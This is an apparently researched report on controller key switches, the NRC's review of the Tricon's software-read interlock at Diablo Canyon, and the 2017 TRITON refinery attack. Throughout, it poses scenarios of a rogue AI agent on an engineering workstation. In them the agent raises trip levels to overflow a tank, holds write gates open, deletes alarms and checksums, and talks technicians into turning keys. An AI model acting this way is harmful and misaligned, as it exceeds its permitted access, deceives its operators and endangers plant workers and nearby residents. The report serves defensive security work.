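RUN is the normal position. The Tricon runs its program, and outside computers can only read from it.

REMOTE also keeps the program running and blocks changes to it, but it lets a computer write values to any variable that the programmer marked as read/write. If the tank's trip level is such a variable, a computer could raise it from 90 to 110 per cent. The sensor can never report 110 per cent, so the trip would never act. A computer could not change a trip level written into the logic as a constant.

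PROGRAM gives TriStation control of the Tricon. In this position, an engineer can replace the whole program or download a change to it, and outside computers can write values, according to *Value of PLC Key Switch Monitoring to Keep Critical Systems More Secure* (2021), an article from the industrial security company Dragos. *DI&C-ISG-04 Conformance Report* (McDonald, 2011) describes the procedure planned for the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California. The engineer opens the current program with a password, edits and compiles it, connects the workstation, turns the key to PROGRAM and downloads the new version. The Tricon then changes the program's version number, which sets off an alarm.

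In the STOP position, the Tricon halts the program, stops reading its inputs and sets most of its outputs to zero. The tank's upstream valve would then close if it was designed to spring shut without a signal. However, Invensys' *TriStation 1131 Developer's Guide* (2006) describes a setting, off by default, that prevents STOP from halting the program. Engineers choose this setting in the project and download it with the rest of the project, so an earlier program write can determine whether STOP halts the program.

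The documents conflict on whether REMOTE allows writes. In one passage, McDonald writes that the Tricon ignores all write messages unless the key is in PROGRAM. According to Invensys' general description and Dragos' summary of the TriStation manual, REMOTE accepts value writes. Invensys and Dragos are probably right, since accepting value writes is all that distinguishes REMOTE from RUN. A plant can check its own controller by trying a harmless write during a shutdown with the key in REMOTE.

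### Three readings and a vote

A Tricon has three main processors, which run the same program in parallel and vote, so that a fault in one doesn't disable the trip. The key switch has three sets of contacts, called gangs, one for each processor. Each processor reads its gang as a two-bit number: 00 for STOP, 01 for PROGRAM, 10 for RUN and 11 for REMOTE. The processors vote on these readings, and the Tricon acts on the result.

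If the key is in RUN and a fault in the third gang changes its second bit, the processors read 10, 10 and 11. On its own, the third processor would read the key position as REMOTE and start accepting value writes. The other two outvote it, so the Tricon stays in RUN.

The numbering also helps slightly, because 10 and 01 differ in both bits, so a single wrong bit can't make RUN look like PROGRAM. One wrong bit could still make REMOTE look like PROGRAM, but only to one processor, and the other two would again outvote it.

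If each gang has an independent probability *p* of giving a wrong reading, the probability that at least two are wrong is

3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³ = 3*p*² − 2*p*³.

If *p* is 1 in 1,000, the chance of two wrong readings is about 3 in a million. Those readings would also have to match to win the vote.

The vote doesn't help if someone alters the firmware in all three processors. They would still read the key position as RUN, but they could accept a new program anyway. Adding more processors that run the same code wouldn't prevent this. The Tricon's key is therefore a position-reading interlock. US nuclear engineers have disagreed about whether it meets the NRC's guidance.

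According to Invensys, the official way to update the firmware requires a technician to remove the module from its chassis and use specialised tools that the company doesn't sell to customers. No key position allows a firmware update from the workstation. These restrictions wouldn't stop an attacker who found a flaw like the one in the WAGO controller.

### A gate that the program can open

Outside computers can normally only read from a Tricon in RUN, but Dragos explains that the Tricon's own program can open a gate that lets them write values for a limited period, without anyone turning the key. One instruction in Triconex's standard library opens the gate and another closes it. Writes to the program itself remain blocked throughout.

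A gate lets technicians adjust a value without turning the key to a position that allows much more. McDonald describes a second physical switch at Diablo Canyon that takes a channel out of service for testing or a setpoint change. The maintenance workstation can write values only when that switch allows it. People at the plant therefore control when writes are possible, although the Tricon's software still does the blocking.

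Invensys' guide describes a setting, on by default, that stops outside devices from writing directly to outputs even when the gate is open. The communication module also has its own read and write permissions, and each variable needs a read/write label. All of these are software permissions that an engineer can change from TriStation.

The more serious weakness is that whoever wrote the current program decided when the gate opens. If an AI agent could download a program while the key was in PROGRAM, it could add an instruction that held the gate open permanently. If an engineer then turned the key back to RUN and removed it, everything would look normal at the cabinet, but a computer on the network could still change the trip level. Anyone reviewing a Tricon program should therefore search it for gate instructions before returning the key to RUN.

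### RUN, REMOTE and PROGRAM on a Logix controller

The Logix switch has three positions, RUN, REM and PROG, but the controller has five modes because REM covers three of them. Rockwell Automation's *Controller Operation Modes* lists what the controller can do in each mode.

With the switch in RUN, a Logix controller runs its program and blocks online edits, downloads and mode changes by software. It also blocks firmware updates, according to Rockwell Automation's *Change the Operation Mode*. It still accepts data from other controllers, and nothing on the list of blocked functions would stop an operator from changing the tank's setpoint. This is sensible for an ordinary controller, which would be of little use if operators needed a key to adjust the level, but it means RUN protects a Logix controller less than it protects a Tricon.

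PROG halts the program and sets the outputs to states the designers chose in advance. Engineers can edit and download programs, but software can't change the mode, so someone has to turn the switch before the program runs again. Rockwell Automation warns against using PROG as an emergency stop because the change in outputs can itself be dangerous.

In the REM position, the programming software sets the mode. It can select Remote Run, which runs the program as usual but allows online edits; Remote Program, which halts the program and allows downloads; or Remote Test, which runs the logic without controlling the outputs. Anyone with a suitable connection and the necessary permissions can therefore do from the workstation most of what would otherwise require turning the key at the cabinet.

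Remote Run doesn't prevent downloads to a controller, although Rockwell Automation lists them among the things a controller can't do in that mode. Rockwell Automation's *Examples of download process warning messages* explains that the programming software changes the controller to Remote Program, performs the download and then prompts the user to restore the original mode. With the switch in RUN, the software can't change the mode, and its Download button stays disabled until someone moves the switch. An agent might bypass the button by sending its own messages, so protection depends on the controller rejecting them.

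The mode in REM also depends on the switch's previous position. Turning it from RUN to REM leaves the controller in Remote Run, and turning it from PROG to REM leaves it in Remote Program, with the process still halted. Dragos reports that this confuses technicians, who expect the program to start again. To restart it, they have to turn the switch to RUN and back to REM, or change the mode from the workstation.

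Rockwell Automation calls the keyswitch a mechanical means of improving security but does not explain how it blocks a write. In RUN, the controller can exchange data over a network while rejecting edits sent over the same network. A switch that broke the data line would stop both, so something must distinguish data from edits, almost certainly firmware that reads the switch.

### What an agent could change in each position

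This table compares the positions, assuming that the firmware works as designed and that the agent has whatever passwords it needs.

| Position | Value write | Change to part of the program | Full download | Start or stop the program from software | Firmware update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tricon RUN | Only through a gate | No | No | No | No |
| Tricon REMOTE | Yes, to read/write variables | No | No | No | No |
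| Tricon PROGRAM | Yes, to read/write variables | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Tricon STOP | Program normally halted | No | No | No | No |
| Logix RUN | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Logix REM | Yes | Yes | Yes, after software changes the mode | Yes | Yes |
| Logix PROG | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The table leaves out forces, which the makers' descriptions of the positions don't cover. TriStation can intervene in a similar way by disabling individual inputs and outputs, unless the setting that allows this, which is on by default, has been turned off. RUN should prevent this too, because it gives TriStation read-only access.

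The Tricon's REMOTE position is easy to confuse with the Logix controller's REM. A site rule of only "never leave the key in PROGRAM" would protect a Tricon's program, but anyone who could reach a Logix controller while its key was in REM could still change its program.

Suppose an agent is working in an engineer's session on a workstation that serves both of the tank's controllers. With both keys in RUN and no gate open, the agent can't change either program, but it can still raise the level setpoint far enough to cause a trip. It can also edit the project files on the workstation, and an engineer might later turn a key and download one of them without noticing the change.

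If someone turns the Logix switch to REM, the agent can delete the 80 per cent alarm with an online edit while the tank stays in operation. It could also halt the controller, download a different program and restart the controller without anyone going near the cabinet. The Tricon's trip would still stop the tank from overflowing.

Leaving the Tricon in REMOTE could let the agent overflow the tank, even with the Logix switch in RUN. If the trip level and the level controller's target are both writable variables and nothing checks the new values, the agent could raise the trip level to 110 per cent and then set the target to 105. The inlet valve would stay open as the tank overflowed. This would take one value write to each controller and change neither program.

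With the Tricon's key in PROGRAM, the agent could download logic that removes the trip altogether. Attackers found a real safety controller's key in that position in 2017. Turning the key to STOP would block the download, but it would also stop the trip logic from running, so STOP isn't a position for normal operation.

If the Logix switch is in PROG, the level control has already halted. The agent can download a new program but can't start it. A technician who then turns the switch to RUN will start whatever program the agent left in the controller. If the technician turns it to REM instead, the agent can start the program itself.

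The agent can't turn either key, but it may be able to persuade a technician who trusts its advice to do so by saying that an update requires it. The request wouldn't seem strange, since Rockwell Automation's own software displays an instruction to move the keyswitch to REM or PROG before a download.

Checks in the controller's program can limit which values an agent can write in RUN. *Secure PLC Coding Practices* (2021), a list of 20 recommendations, advises programmers to have the controller reject or flag values outside a permitted range, even if the operators' screen already checks them. It gives the example of an alarm timer maliciously changed from 1.3 seconds to five minutes. On the tank, the Logix program could reject any setpoint above 70 per cent. An agent with engineering access could delete that check with the key in REM, but not in RUN.

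### Removing the key

The basic advice is to leave the controller in RUN and take the key away. Invensys describes removing the key and storing it securely as normal practice for the Tricon, and Rockwell Automation recommends the same for ControlLogix 5580 controllers while they are operating.

Removing the key slows people down, but makes no direct difference to an agent, which couldn't have turned it anyway. A technician who has to collect the key from a supervisor will probably have to explain what the change is for, and the supervisor can note who took it and when it came back. For the newer ControlLogix 5590, Rockwell Automation's *Change the Operation Mode* refers only to a "switch" and drops the advice about removing a key. If that model has no removable key, a plant could get some of the same effect by locking the cabinet.

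MITRE's guidance is looser. *Operating Mode Restriction*, an entry in its D3FEND catalogue of defensive techniques, also recommends removing the key but gives "run or remote" as examples of suitable positions for normal operation. The remote position would keep a Tricon's program protected from changes but expose its writable values, and on a Logix controller it would expose the program as well. *Secure PLC Coding Practices* gives the better rule, which is to keep the controller in RUN.

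Mustard and Ayala (2024), in *Security Resides in PLC Run Mode*, consider the key the most effective way to prevent unauthorised program changes, but write that maintenance teams routinely leave it in Program or Remote for convenience. Otherwise, someone has to walk to the controller to turn the key, go back to the workstation to make the change, and then return to the controller to restore the key. Mustard and Ayala are experienced practitioners but give no figures, so it is hard to know how common the practice is. AI agents could well make it worse, because an engineer who gets a dozen useful suggestions a day from an agent will have more reason to leave the switch in Remote.

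### Alarms and records

Because people forget to turn the key back, *Secure PLC Coding Practices* recommends an alarm whenever a controller isn't in RUN. Operators who know that someone is working on the system can acknowledge the alarm. The screen should then alert them again towards the end of the shift, so that the controller isn't still out of RUN when the next crew takes over. The document allows plants to consider disabling the alarm during development or testing, but only if they isolate the plant from higher levels of the network.

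Such an alarm is fairly easy to build on both Tricon and Logix controllers. A Tricon program can read the voted key position and raise an alarm when it changes. For Logix controllers, Dragos shows how to read the mode with a standard instruction and send separate alarms for Remote and Program to the operators' screen. Its engineers prefer to put this logic in the controller because scripts on the operators' computers are easier to reach and alter.

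An agent that can change the program could also delete the alarm. Dragos acknowledges that an attacker might disable the alarm's logic and suggests a second alarm for that event, but a full download could remove both. If the key starts in RUN, the alarm should still reach the operators before the first edit, because someone has to turn the key before an agent can edit the program. The operators get no such warning if the key was already in REM, or if they acknowledged the alarm earlier and assume that the engineer is still making the planned change.

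A record of program changes partly fills that gap. *Secure PLC Coding Practices* recommends comparing a checksum, a short number calculated from the program, with the value for the approved version. Some Siemens and Rockwell Automation controllers can supply the checksum. For others, the list suggests that a workstation or operators' computer calculate it, perhaps once a day. Periodic checks would miss a change that someone made and reversed between them, and an agent on the same workstation might be able to falsify the result. A separate computer with read-only access would be a better place for the comparison.

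Login records are less informative. According to Invensys, TriStation 4.7, with its enhanced security option, logs every attempt to open a project, successful or not. But an agent that uses an engineer's open session won't appear as a separate user. Comparing the program and key records can reveal more. If the checksum changes while the key stays in RUN, either one of the records is wrong or a write got past the firmware's check, and the plant should investigate before it relies on that controller again.

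## The US nuclear argument over a key switch read by software

The NRC's staff drafted their rule on hardwired interlocks in 2007. Point 10 of the 2009 version does not accept relying on software to disconnect a workstation. The key switch on the Tricon controller doesn't disconnect anything. The controller's processors read the switch's position, and their software determines which writes to refuse. PG&E, which owns the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, still chose the Tricon to help protect the plant's two reactors. The Tricon's maker reported that the switch fully met point 10. A member of the NRC's advisory committee asked whether an intruder could fool the switch. The NRC eventually approved the system, but wrote that the Tricon did not fully meet the rule.

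### The system PG&E proposed

Each reactor has a protection system that shuts it down or starts emergency equipment when a measurement crosses a limit. On 26 October 2011, PG&E asked the NRC for permission to replace the part that compares the measurements with the limits. The NRC's *Diablo Canyon Power Plant, Units 1 and 2* (2016), which contains the approval and the safety evaluation behind it, describes a design with four protection sets and no data links between them. Each set has two platforms, a Tricon and Westinghouse's Advanced Logic System (ALS). The ALS uses field-programmable gate arrays, chips whose circuits engineers configure in advance, rather than a program running on a processor.

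The four sets send their results to older voting equipment that runs no software and that PG&E planned to keep. Some functions need two votes out of four, and others two out of three. If an intruder rewrote one Tricon so that it never voted for a shutdown, the other sets could still supply two votes. The intruder would have to stop three sets from voting to block a two-out-of-four function, although altering two would be enough to cause a false shutdown. Restricting each workstation to one set, which is also part of point 10, therefore limits the harm from a bad change.

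PG&E had a different reason for using two platforms. A single software fault could disable the Tricons in all four sets at once, and PG&E wanted the plant to respond automatically even then. So it gave the ALS three measurements for which the old system had relied on operators as the backup: reactor coolant flow, containment pressure and pressurizer pressure. Ken Schrader, the PG&E engineer responsible for the application, explained this on 4 April 2016 to a subcommittee of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), a panel of experts that advises the NRC. The NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems* (2016) is the transcript of that meeting.

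Each protection set would also have two maintenance workstations, one for the Tricon and one for the ALS. PG&E had first planned a single shared computer, but the NRC's staff asked how the company would know that an update to one maker's software hadn't disturbed the other's. PG&E found that hard to answer and chose separate workstations. They would have no connection to the internet, the plant network or the other protection sets.

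The two computers in each set would still share a keyboard, screen and mouse through a selector switch. Myron Hecht, a consultant to the subcommittee, asked whether this switch was purely mechanical. Scott Patterson, one of the system's main designers, said it contained some software. PG&E had considered the switch's cybersecurity but didn't class it as safety equipment.

### Invensys reports no deviation

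Invensys, which then made the Tricon, had compared the design with the NRC's guidance before PG&E applied. In the resulting September 2011 report, McDonald quotes point 10 in full, including the sentence that rules out software disconnection, and the deviations column beside it reads "None".

McDonald argues that several layers protect the program: the key switch, the reliable design of the Tricon's communication module, settings that refuse connections from unknown computers on the network, and the passwords in the TriStation programming software. McDonald calls the key switch "a physical interlock", then explains in the next few lines how the three processors read its position, vote on it and use the result to carry out the switch's functions.

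This description is accurate, but it doesn't support the entry in the column. Point 10 calls for a hardwired interlock or a physical disconnection, and the report identifies neither in the path from the workstation to the processors. The network settings and passwords are software permissions, so altered firmware could ignore them as well as the key.

The two sides may disagree partly because they had different kinds of change in mind. McDonald writes that the layers prevent "inadvertent" program changes, and they look strong for that purpose. A password stops an engineer from casually opening the wrong project, and the vote stops a broken switch contact from unlocking the controller. Point 10 says that safety software should be protected from alteration, without limiting this to accidents.

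The report also cites tests by an outside company, Wurldtech, which sent malformed messages and floods of traffic to a Tricon while monitoring one of its outputs. The program kept running undisturbed. The tests are useful evidence that bad network traffic won't stop the protection functions, but they are little help in judging what a correctly formed write would do if the controller's software wrongly registered the key as being in PROGRAM.

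Invensys also had a practical reason to report no deviation, since an applicant that admitted one would have to justify its alternative. The NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems* (2014) records an earlier meeting at which John Thorp, an NRC branch chief, called compliance with the interim guidance more or less "the fast track" to approval. Even so, by February 2014 the NRC had sent PG&E 67 requests for further information, and approval was still almost three years away.

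### "Can the system be spoofed?"

The NRC approved the Tricon as a general platform in May 2012. By the April 2016 meeting, the NRC's staff had finished their evaluation, and the only open issue was whether the equipment would withstand an earthquake.

The key switch came up when Hecht asked whether the maintenance workstations could be attached while the system was operating. Patterson said they always were, but that data normally flowed only from the protection equipment to the workstations. To send anything back to the ALS, a technician would have to connect a cable. On the Tricon, someone would have to use the key switch and an "out of service" switch.

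John Stetkar, a committee member, had noticed passages in the draft evaluation about software that reads the key's position. He asked whether it was "physically impossible" for the workstation to communicate with the Tricon's program while the key was in RUN, or whether someone could alter the internal software so that it read RUN as PROGRAM.

Rossnyev Alvarado, who had reviewed the system's communications for the NRC, answered that some variables could be changed in RUN. Stetkar already knew that, and repeated that the question was about the program and whether the system could be "spoofed". Patterson replied, "No, I don't believe so," and pointed to the NRC's approval of the Tricon. Schrader confirmed that PG&E was relying on that approval and added that Invensys had explained in detail how the switch worked, to which Stetkar replied that he hoped that was true.

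Stetkar then described a scenario in which an intruder changes the routine that reads the key's position. The key stays in RUN, but the Tricon behaves as if it were in PROGRAM, and the intruder changes the program without the operators knowing. Schrader said that an alarm sounds in the control room whenever the key leaves RUN. Stetkar pointed out that the key never leaves RUN in this scenario. Schrader replied that PG&E's cybersecurity included "multiple barriers" against such an attack, but he didn't want to go into the details. Stetkar accepted this and moved on.

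Nobody present said the change was physically impossible. That would have been hard to claim for a position-reading interlock, because the same physical connection carries the writes in every key position. PG&E's appeal to the platform approval also did little to answer Stetkar's question. An approval can establish that the switch works as designed, but Stetkar was asking what would happen if someone changed the design.

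The alarm offers less protection in this scenario than Schrader's answer suggested. According to the NRC's evaluation, the Tricon itself monitors the key's position. Richard Stattel, the NRC's lead reviewer, told the subcommittee that the Tricon also drives outputs to the plant's alarm system. An intruder who could rewrite the routine that reads the key might therefore also be able to keep the alarm silent, even if someone turned the key.

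PG&E's position has some force, though, because Stetkar didn't explain how the intruder would get at the routine. The official way to update the Tricon's firmware involves taking a module out of its chassis, so an intruder would need a less direct route, such as tampering with the software before delivery. Samir Darbali, another NRC reviewer, said that the makers had assessed their own facilities for weaknesses, restricted who could change the code and reviewed it for unauthorised additions. When Charles Brown, the subcommittee's chair, asked about someone walking in and hacking into a development computer, Darbali answered that every change was recorded. Such a record would help investigators after an attack, provided the hacker couldn't change it too.

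The other route would be a flaw in the installed firmware, like the one Forescout used against the WAGO controller. The evaluation doesn't report any such flaw in the Tricon, but it does describe a different fault, which was the subject of a product alert in October 2011. Some of the Tricon's output modules, including a model approved for nuclear use, could change their outputs spuriously in certain circumstances, and Invensys had to revise the modules' firmware. The fault had nothing to do with the key, and the version chosen for Diablo Canyon already contained the correction. But it shows that a firmware fault can get through a development process that nuclear regulators have approved, so the routine that reads the key could also have one.

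### What the out-of-service switch adds

The NRC's evaluation describes a more limited role for the out-of-service switch than Patterson's answer to Hecht, which made it sound like a second barrier behind the key. With the key in RUN, the Tricon accepts changes only to certain variables, and only after someone operates the out-of-service switch for the function concerned and the maintenance workstation confirms that the function is out of service. The Tricon's program then allows value writes. Operating any of these switches also sets off an alarm.

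The switch requires a person at the equipment, and its alarm alerts the control room that the work has begun. But the switch controls values, and Stetkar had asked about the program. The evaluation doesn't describe the switch as a condition for downloading a new program.

On REMOTE, where the Tricon documents conflict, the evaluation agrees with Invensys' general description that the position accepts value writes.

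The amendments also changed the definition of a routine test so that, for the new equipment, technicians would have to check by hand that the setpoints and adjustable parameters were correct. This check could catch a wrong value from a mistake, an intruder or an AI agent, although possibly not until the next test.

### The platform that needed a cable

The ALS handled the same problem much more simply. In normal operation it sends data to its workstation through ports that can't receive any, whatever software either side is running. When Brown asked whether this depended on a particular wiring connection, Stattel answered that "the circuitry doesn't exist."

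The ALS has a separate two-way link for testing and adjustment. Alvarado told the subcommittee that the link's cable is normally disconnected, and that connecting or disconnecting it involves no software. The link works only when a technician has plugged in the cable and a separate input is active. An alarm then sounds in the control room.

Even with the cable in place, the workstation can change only settings such as setpoints. According to the NRC, nobody can change the safety logic without removing a circuit board and using special tools. A gate array is a programmable chip, so a write path to its configuration would have undone the benefit of the missing circuitry. If PG&E has to replace the main logic board, a configuration tool loads the settings into the spare's memory. The tool can't load new logic, but the wrong file could still give the board the wrong settings.

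The Tricon's workstation had no comparable gap in its wiring. It communicated through a port tap, a hardware device that lets data reach the plant computer but lets nothing back. Alvarado explained that the tap carries data both ways between the Tricon and its own workstation. Patterson said that data flowed only outwards. The ALS's circuits ensured this, but for the Tricon it held only as long as its software refused writes.

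| | Tricon | ALS |
|---|---|---|
| Normal link to the workstation | Carries data both ways, and software refuses the writes | Can only send |
| To change a setpoint | Turn the key to REMOTE or PROGRAM, or use the out-of-service switch in RUN | Plug in the test cable and activate the enabling input |
| To change the logic | Turn the key to PROGRAM and use TriStation | Remove the board and use special tools |
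| What sets off the alarm | The key leaves RUN, or someone operates an out-of-service switch | The test link becomes active |

Suppose an AI agent had taken over both workstations in one protection set, with the Tricon's key in RUN, its out-of-service switches off and the ALS cable unplugged. The agent could send any message to the Tricon's communication module, and protection would depend on the firmware rejecting them all, but it couldn't send anything to the ALS. A very capable agent might find a flaw in the Tricon arrangement, but greater skill wouldn't help it reach the ALS unless it could persuade someone to plug in the cable.

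The ALS also relied on human rules. Each protection set contains two ALS units, which separate teams designed so that one mistake wouldn't disable both. According to Alvarado, the plant's procedures required technicians to connect the test cable to only one unit at a time. While the cable was connected, an agent on that workstation could have changed that unit's settings. The other unit would have kept performing its safety functions.

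PG&E hadn't chosen the ALS for its resistance to unwanted writes, but the company's application included two approaches to point 10 in the same cabinets. That makes it hard to argue that physical disconnection was impractical for this kind of work. The cable is somewhat inconvenient because a technician has to go to the equipment for every adjustment, but the Tricon's key and out-of-service switch require that too.

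### Compliant, but not fully

The NRC issued its approval on 21 December 2016. The section on point 10 first concludes that the Tricon and the ALS both comply. A few lines later, it says that the Tricon "does not fully meet" point 10 and that PG&E had justified an alternative, which combined administrative controls with the system's design. The evaluation attributes the shortfall to the key switch, which "relies on software" to allow the connection with TriStation.

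These statements are compatible if "complies" means that the staff accepted another way to achieve the same purpose, which they could do because the guidance wasn't binding. But the wording could easily mislead someone who read only the conclusion. In April, Alvarado had told the subcommittee simply that both platforms complied with the guidance. McDonald's "None" was wrong by the NRC's own account, even though the system passed.

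In support of the alternative, the evaluation lists several features:

- Each Tricon workstation can communicate only with the Tricon in its own protection set.
- The port tap provides a further level of protection.
- Plant procedures control who can get the key.
- The control room receives an alarm when the key leaves RUN.
- Value changes in RUN require the out-of-service switch and a confirmation from the workstation.

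The first of these is the strongest. Point 10 explicitly rejects software disconnection as part of its demand that a workstation change only one division at a time. PG&E met that demand well, because no cable ran from a workstation to another protection set. It fell short on the other demand, that nobody should be able to change safety software during operation. Within a single set, only software prevented a connected workstation from changing the Tricon's program while the key was in RUN.

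This makes the NRC's decision easier to defend. If an intruder defeated one Tricon's key-reading routine, the vote would still include sets that the same workstation couldn't reach. To block a two-out-of-four function, the intruder would have to repeat the attack from at least two more workstations, all in a locked area, or get a hidden flaw into every Tricon before delivery.

The plant also had some protection if every Tricon failed. Stattel told the subcommittee that nobody could show that the Tricon was immune to a software fault common to all four sets. The safety analysis therefore assumed that all the Tricon's functions had failed in all four sets, and looked for another way to keep the reactor safe in each accident. The alternatives were meant to be automatic, and included the ALS and nuclear instruments wired directly to the voting equipment. PG&E and the NRC's staff said the new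 design no longer relied on operators to make up for a software fault in the protection system.

Stetkar wasn't satisfied that these alternatives would act automatically in every case. One concern was the backup water supply for the steam generators, which remove heat from the reactor. The staff said a separate system would start it if the Tricons failed, but Stetkar had seen plants where that system stops working once the reactor has shut down. The other concern was a steam pipe breaking outside the containment building, because the only automatic signal Stetkar could find to isolate the pipe came from the Tricon. Operators would still have manual controls for both.

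Deliberate tampering could also be worse than the failure in the analysis, in which the Tricon simply stops doing its job, because an altered Tricon might also send false readings. Alvarado and Stattel said that the Tricon supplies some control-room indicators and many alarms, although other readings reach the control room through direct wiring. False readings could delay operators who have to recognize a problem and act by hand.

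On balance, the NRC had good grounds for thinking that the whole plant was adequately protected, but much weaker grounds for treating the key switch as equivalent to a hardwired interlock. The NRC did not claim this equivalence in its evaluation. The difference matters in other industries because a refinery that buys the same controller gets the same key switch, but may not have four separate protection sets, a voting system without software or a second platform of a different design.

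### After the approval

The amendments allowed PG&E to install the system and gave it 120 days to implement the licence changes. They don't establish that the system was installed, and the regulator evaluated the design before it had protected a reactor at Diablo Canyon. The case therefore shows how a regulator weighed a software-read key against its own written rule. It doesn't show whether technicians there would have returned the key to RUN, or how the switch would have withstood a real attack.

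The NRC has since incorporated the rule into Revision 4 of Regulatory Guide 1.152, whose draft left out the wording on hardwired logic. Less explicit wording would give a maker less reason to call a software-read key a physical interlock, but would make it harder for a reviewer to cite the sentence that the key fails to meet.

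## The 2017 attack on a safety controller left in program mode

A little over a year after Stetkar asked whether an intruder could fool the Tricon's key switch, attackers put malware known as TRITON, TRISIS or HatMan on Tricon controllers at a working plant in the Middle East. Someone had left the keys of at least two controllers in PROGRAM, so the attackers didn't have to get past a locked switch. The case is probably still the best public evidence on how much the key protects, because US government agencies and the Tricon's maker investigated it and published their findings.

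### How the attackers reached the controllers

The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) describes the plant as a petrochemical facility. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* calls it a refinery without naming it. According to Hart Energy, the British government placed it in Saudi Arabia, and earlier reports identified it as the Petro Rabigh complex on the Red Sea coast.

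Much of the public detail comes from a US indictment of Evgeny Gladkikh, an employee of a research institute affiliated with Russia's defence ministry. The Justice Department unsealed it in March 2022 and points out that an indictment is only an allegation.

Dark Reading's *Indictment of Russian National Offers Glimpse Into Methodical Targeting of Energy Firm* summarises the alleged sequence. In May 2017 the attackers entered the company's office network and moved to a historian, a server that stores plant data. From there they used stolen credentials to log in to an engineering workstation connected to the Tricons. After installing a back door on the workstation, they learned that some of the Tricons would accept new code only if someone turned a physical key, but others were already in program mode. They chose one of the latter, on equipment for tasks such as sulphur recovery, where a failure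 could cause an explosion or release toxic gas.

Within minutes, the safety system shut the refinery down. Several weeks later, the attackers put a revised version on another Tricon whose key was also in PROGRAM, and within hours the malware had copied itself to other Tricons. The refinery shut down again. The FBI dates the two attacks to June and August. The staff evidently didn't put every key in RUN after the first shutdown, perhaps because they thought an equipment fault had caused it.

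According to the FBI, bugs in the malware caused several controllers to detect an anomaly and put the plant in a safe state, and the investigation that followed found the attackers. CircleID (2017) quoted a similar account that the security company FireEye gave in December 2017. The refinery stayed shut for several days, according to CISA's *Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures of Indicted State-Sponsored Russian Cyber Actors*.

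Andrew Kling, Schneider Electric's director of cybersecurity and architecture, told the trade magazine Control Global that the malware would probably have gone unnoticed if the plant hadn't tripped. In *First cyber attack on unguarded SIS reported* (2018), Kling lists several mistakes by the customer, including a connection between the safety system and a buffer zone on the customer's business side. He thought the most significant mistake was probably leaving the key in PROGRAM. Schneider Electric had an interest in stressing the customer's mistakes, but US government analysts agree with the company about the key.

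### What the attackers may have wanted

The investigators agree that the attackers altered the software in safety controllers and accidentally caused a shutdown. Claims about what the attackers meant to do next are inferences.

The Justice Department alleges that the attackers designed the malware to stop the safety systems from working while everything appeared normal, which would have let them damage the refinery and injure people nearby. Dragos was initially more cautious in *TRISIS Malware* (2017), which it wrote without having all of the malware's files. It considered a plant shutdown the most likely result of such an attack, since physical damage would take detailed knowledge of the process and its other protections.

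Dragos' *TRISIS Takeaways* later argued that a shutdown was unlikely to have been the only goal, because the attackers could have caused one by much simpler means. They also came back after stopping the refinery in June, which suggests that they wanted more than a shutdown.

Disabling a safety system causes damage only if the process also leaves its safe range. In *MAR-17-352-01 HatMan* (2019), CISA therefore judged it very likely that someone had developed a second tool to attack the ordinary control system at the same time. But CISA hadn't seen such a tool and couldn't assess what the malware would do at any particular plant.

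According to the FBI, the attackers broke into a file server after the August attack to find out how the plant had responded. The Justice Department also alleges that in 2018 they researched similar refineries in the United States and tried unsuccessfully to hack the company that owned them. Both actions suggest that the attackers planned to try again, but they don't show what the attackers would have done with a working version of the malware.

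### Whether RUN would have stopped the attack

In 2017, Dragos said that keeping the controller's key in RUN substantially reduces the likelihood of manipulation. In 2021, the company made a stronger claim that is harder to defend, writing that the attack would have failed if the key had been in RUN.

There is good evidence that setting the key to RUN would have stopped the malware as built. ICS-CERT's *Schneider Electric Triconex Tricon (Update B)* (2018), an advisory from the US government's industrial security team, states that the malware needs the key in PROGRAM to install itself. CISA's analysis found that the attackers' tool checked the key's position before going ahead. Schneider Electric reached the same conclusion in a bulletin quoted in Dark Reading's *Schneider Electric Offers Additional Details on Triton Malware*, though the company limited its conclusion to the information gathered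 by then.

According to the indictment, the attackers, working from one workstation, found some of the plant's Tricons with the key in PROGRAM and some without, and they used the ones in PROGRAM. That doesn't prove they couldn't have compromised the others, since they had no reason to try a harder target first. Dark Reading doesn't give the key positions of the controllers to which the second version copied itself. If even one of them was in RUN, Dragos' claim would be wrong.

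The Tricon's software permissions would have done little to stop the attackers. According to Dragos, this model didn't enforce passwords. It could restrict connections to approved computers, but CISA points out that the programming workstation is one of them. Some later models check a digital certificate, but CISA expects that attackers on the workstation could use the certificate stored there. Once the attackers controlled the workstation, the key was the only remaining barrier that didn't depend on who appeared to be connecting.

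Keeping the key in RUN might only have delayed the attackers. They had a back door on the workstation and spent months in the network, so they could have waited for an engineer to turn the key to PROGRAM for a routine change. The wait might have been long, because safety programs should change much less often than ordinary ones, as Dragos notes.

The attackers could also have looked for a flaw that worked with the key in RUN. Nobody knows whether they would have found one, but the Tricon's software did have flaws. Dragos initially reported that the malware used no vulnerability in Schneider Electric's products, but ICS-CERT later listed two, which government analysts and Schneider Electric had discovered during the investigation. According to the FBI, Schneider Electric fixed the problem in a version released in June 2018, but older versions were still in use in 2022.

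Turning the key back doesn't remove an infection either. Dragos' analysts write that RUN and REMOTE are effective against a first infection but do nothing once the controller is compromised, and CISA found the same. Like any switch whose position is read by software, the Tricon's key protects the program only while the controller's own software is intact. This answers part of Stetkar's question, since altered software can ignore the key. But the attackers at this plant seem to have needed the key in PROGRAM before they could alter anything, whereas Stetkar's intruder altered the software with the key in RUN.

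If a technician finds a Tricon's key in PROGRAM and turns it to RUN, the controller may look normal while an attacker still controls it. Schneider Electric offered to analyse data from customers' Tricons for signs of the malware, but Dragos' analysts doubt that any such check can be certain, because malware on the controller could falsify what it reports.

### Why keys stay out of RUN

Operators usually explain leaving the key in PROGRAM as a matter of convenience. Kfir, chief technology officer of the industrial security company Radiflow, writes that they often do it so that engineers can change controllers remotely, and Mustard and Ayala describe the same habit. The habit is easier to understand on an ordinary controller that engineers adjust every week than on a safety controller, whose program may not change for months.

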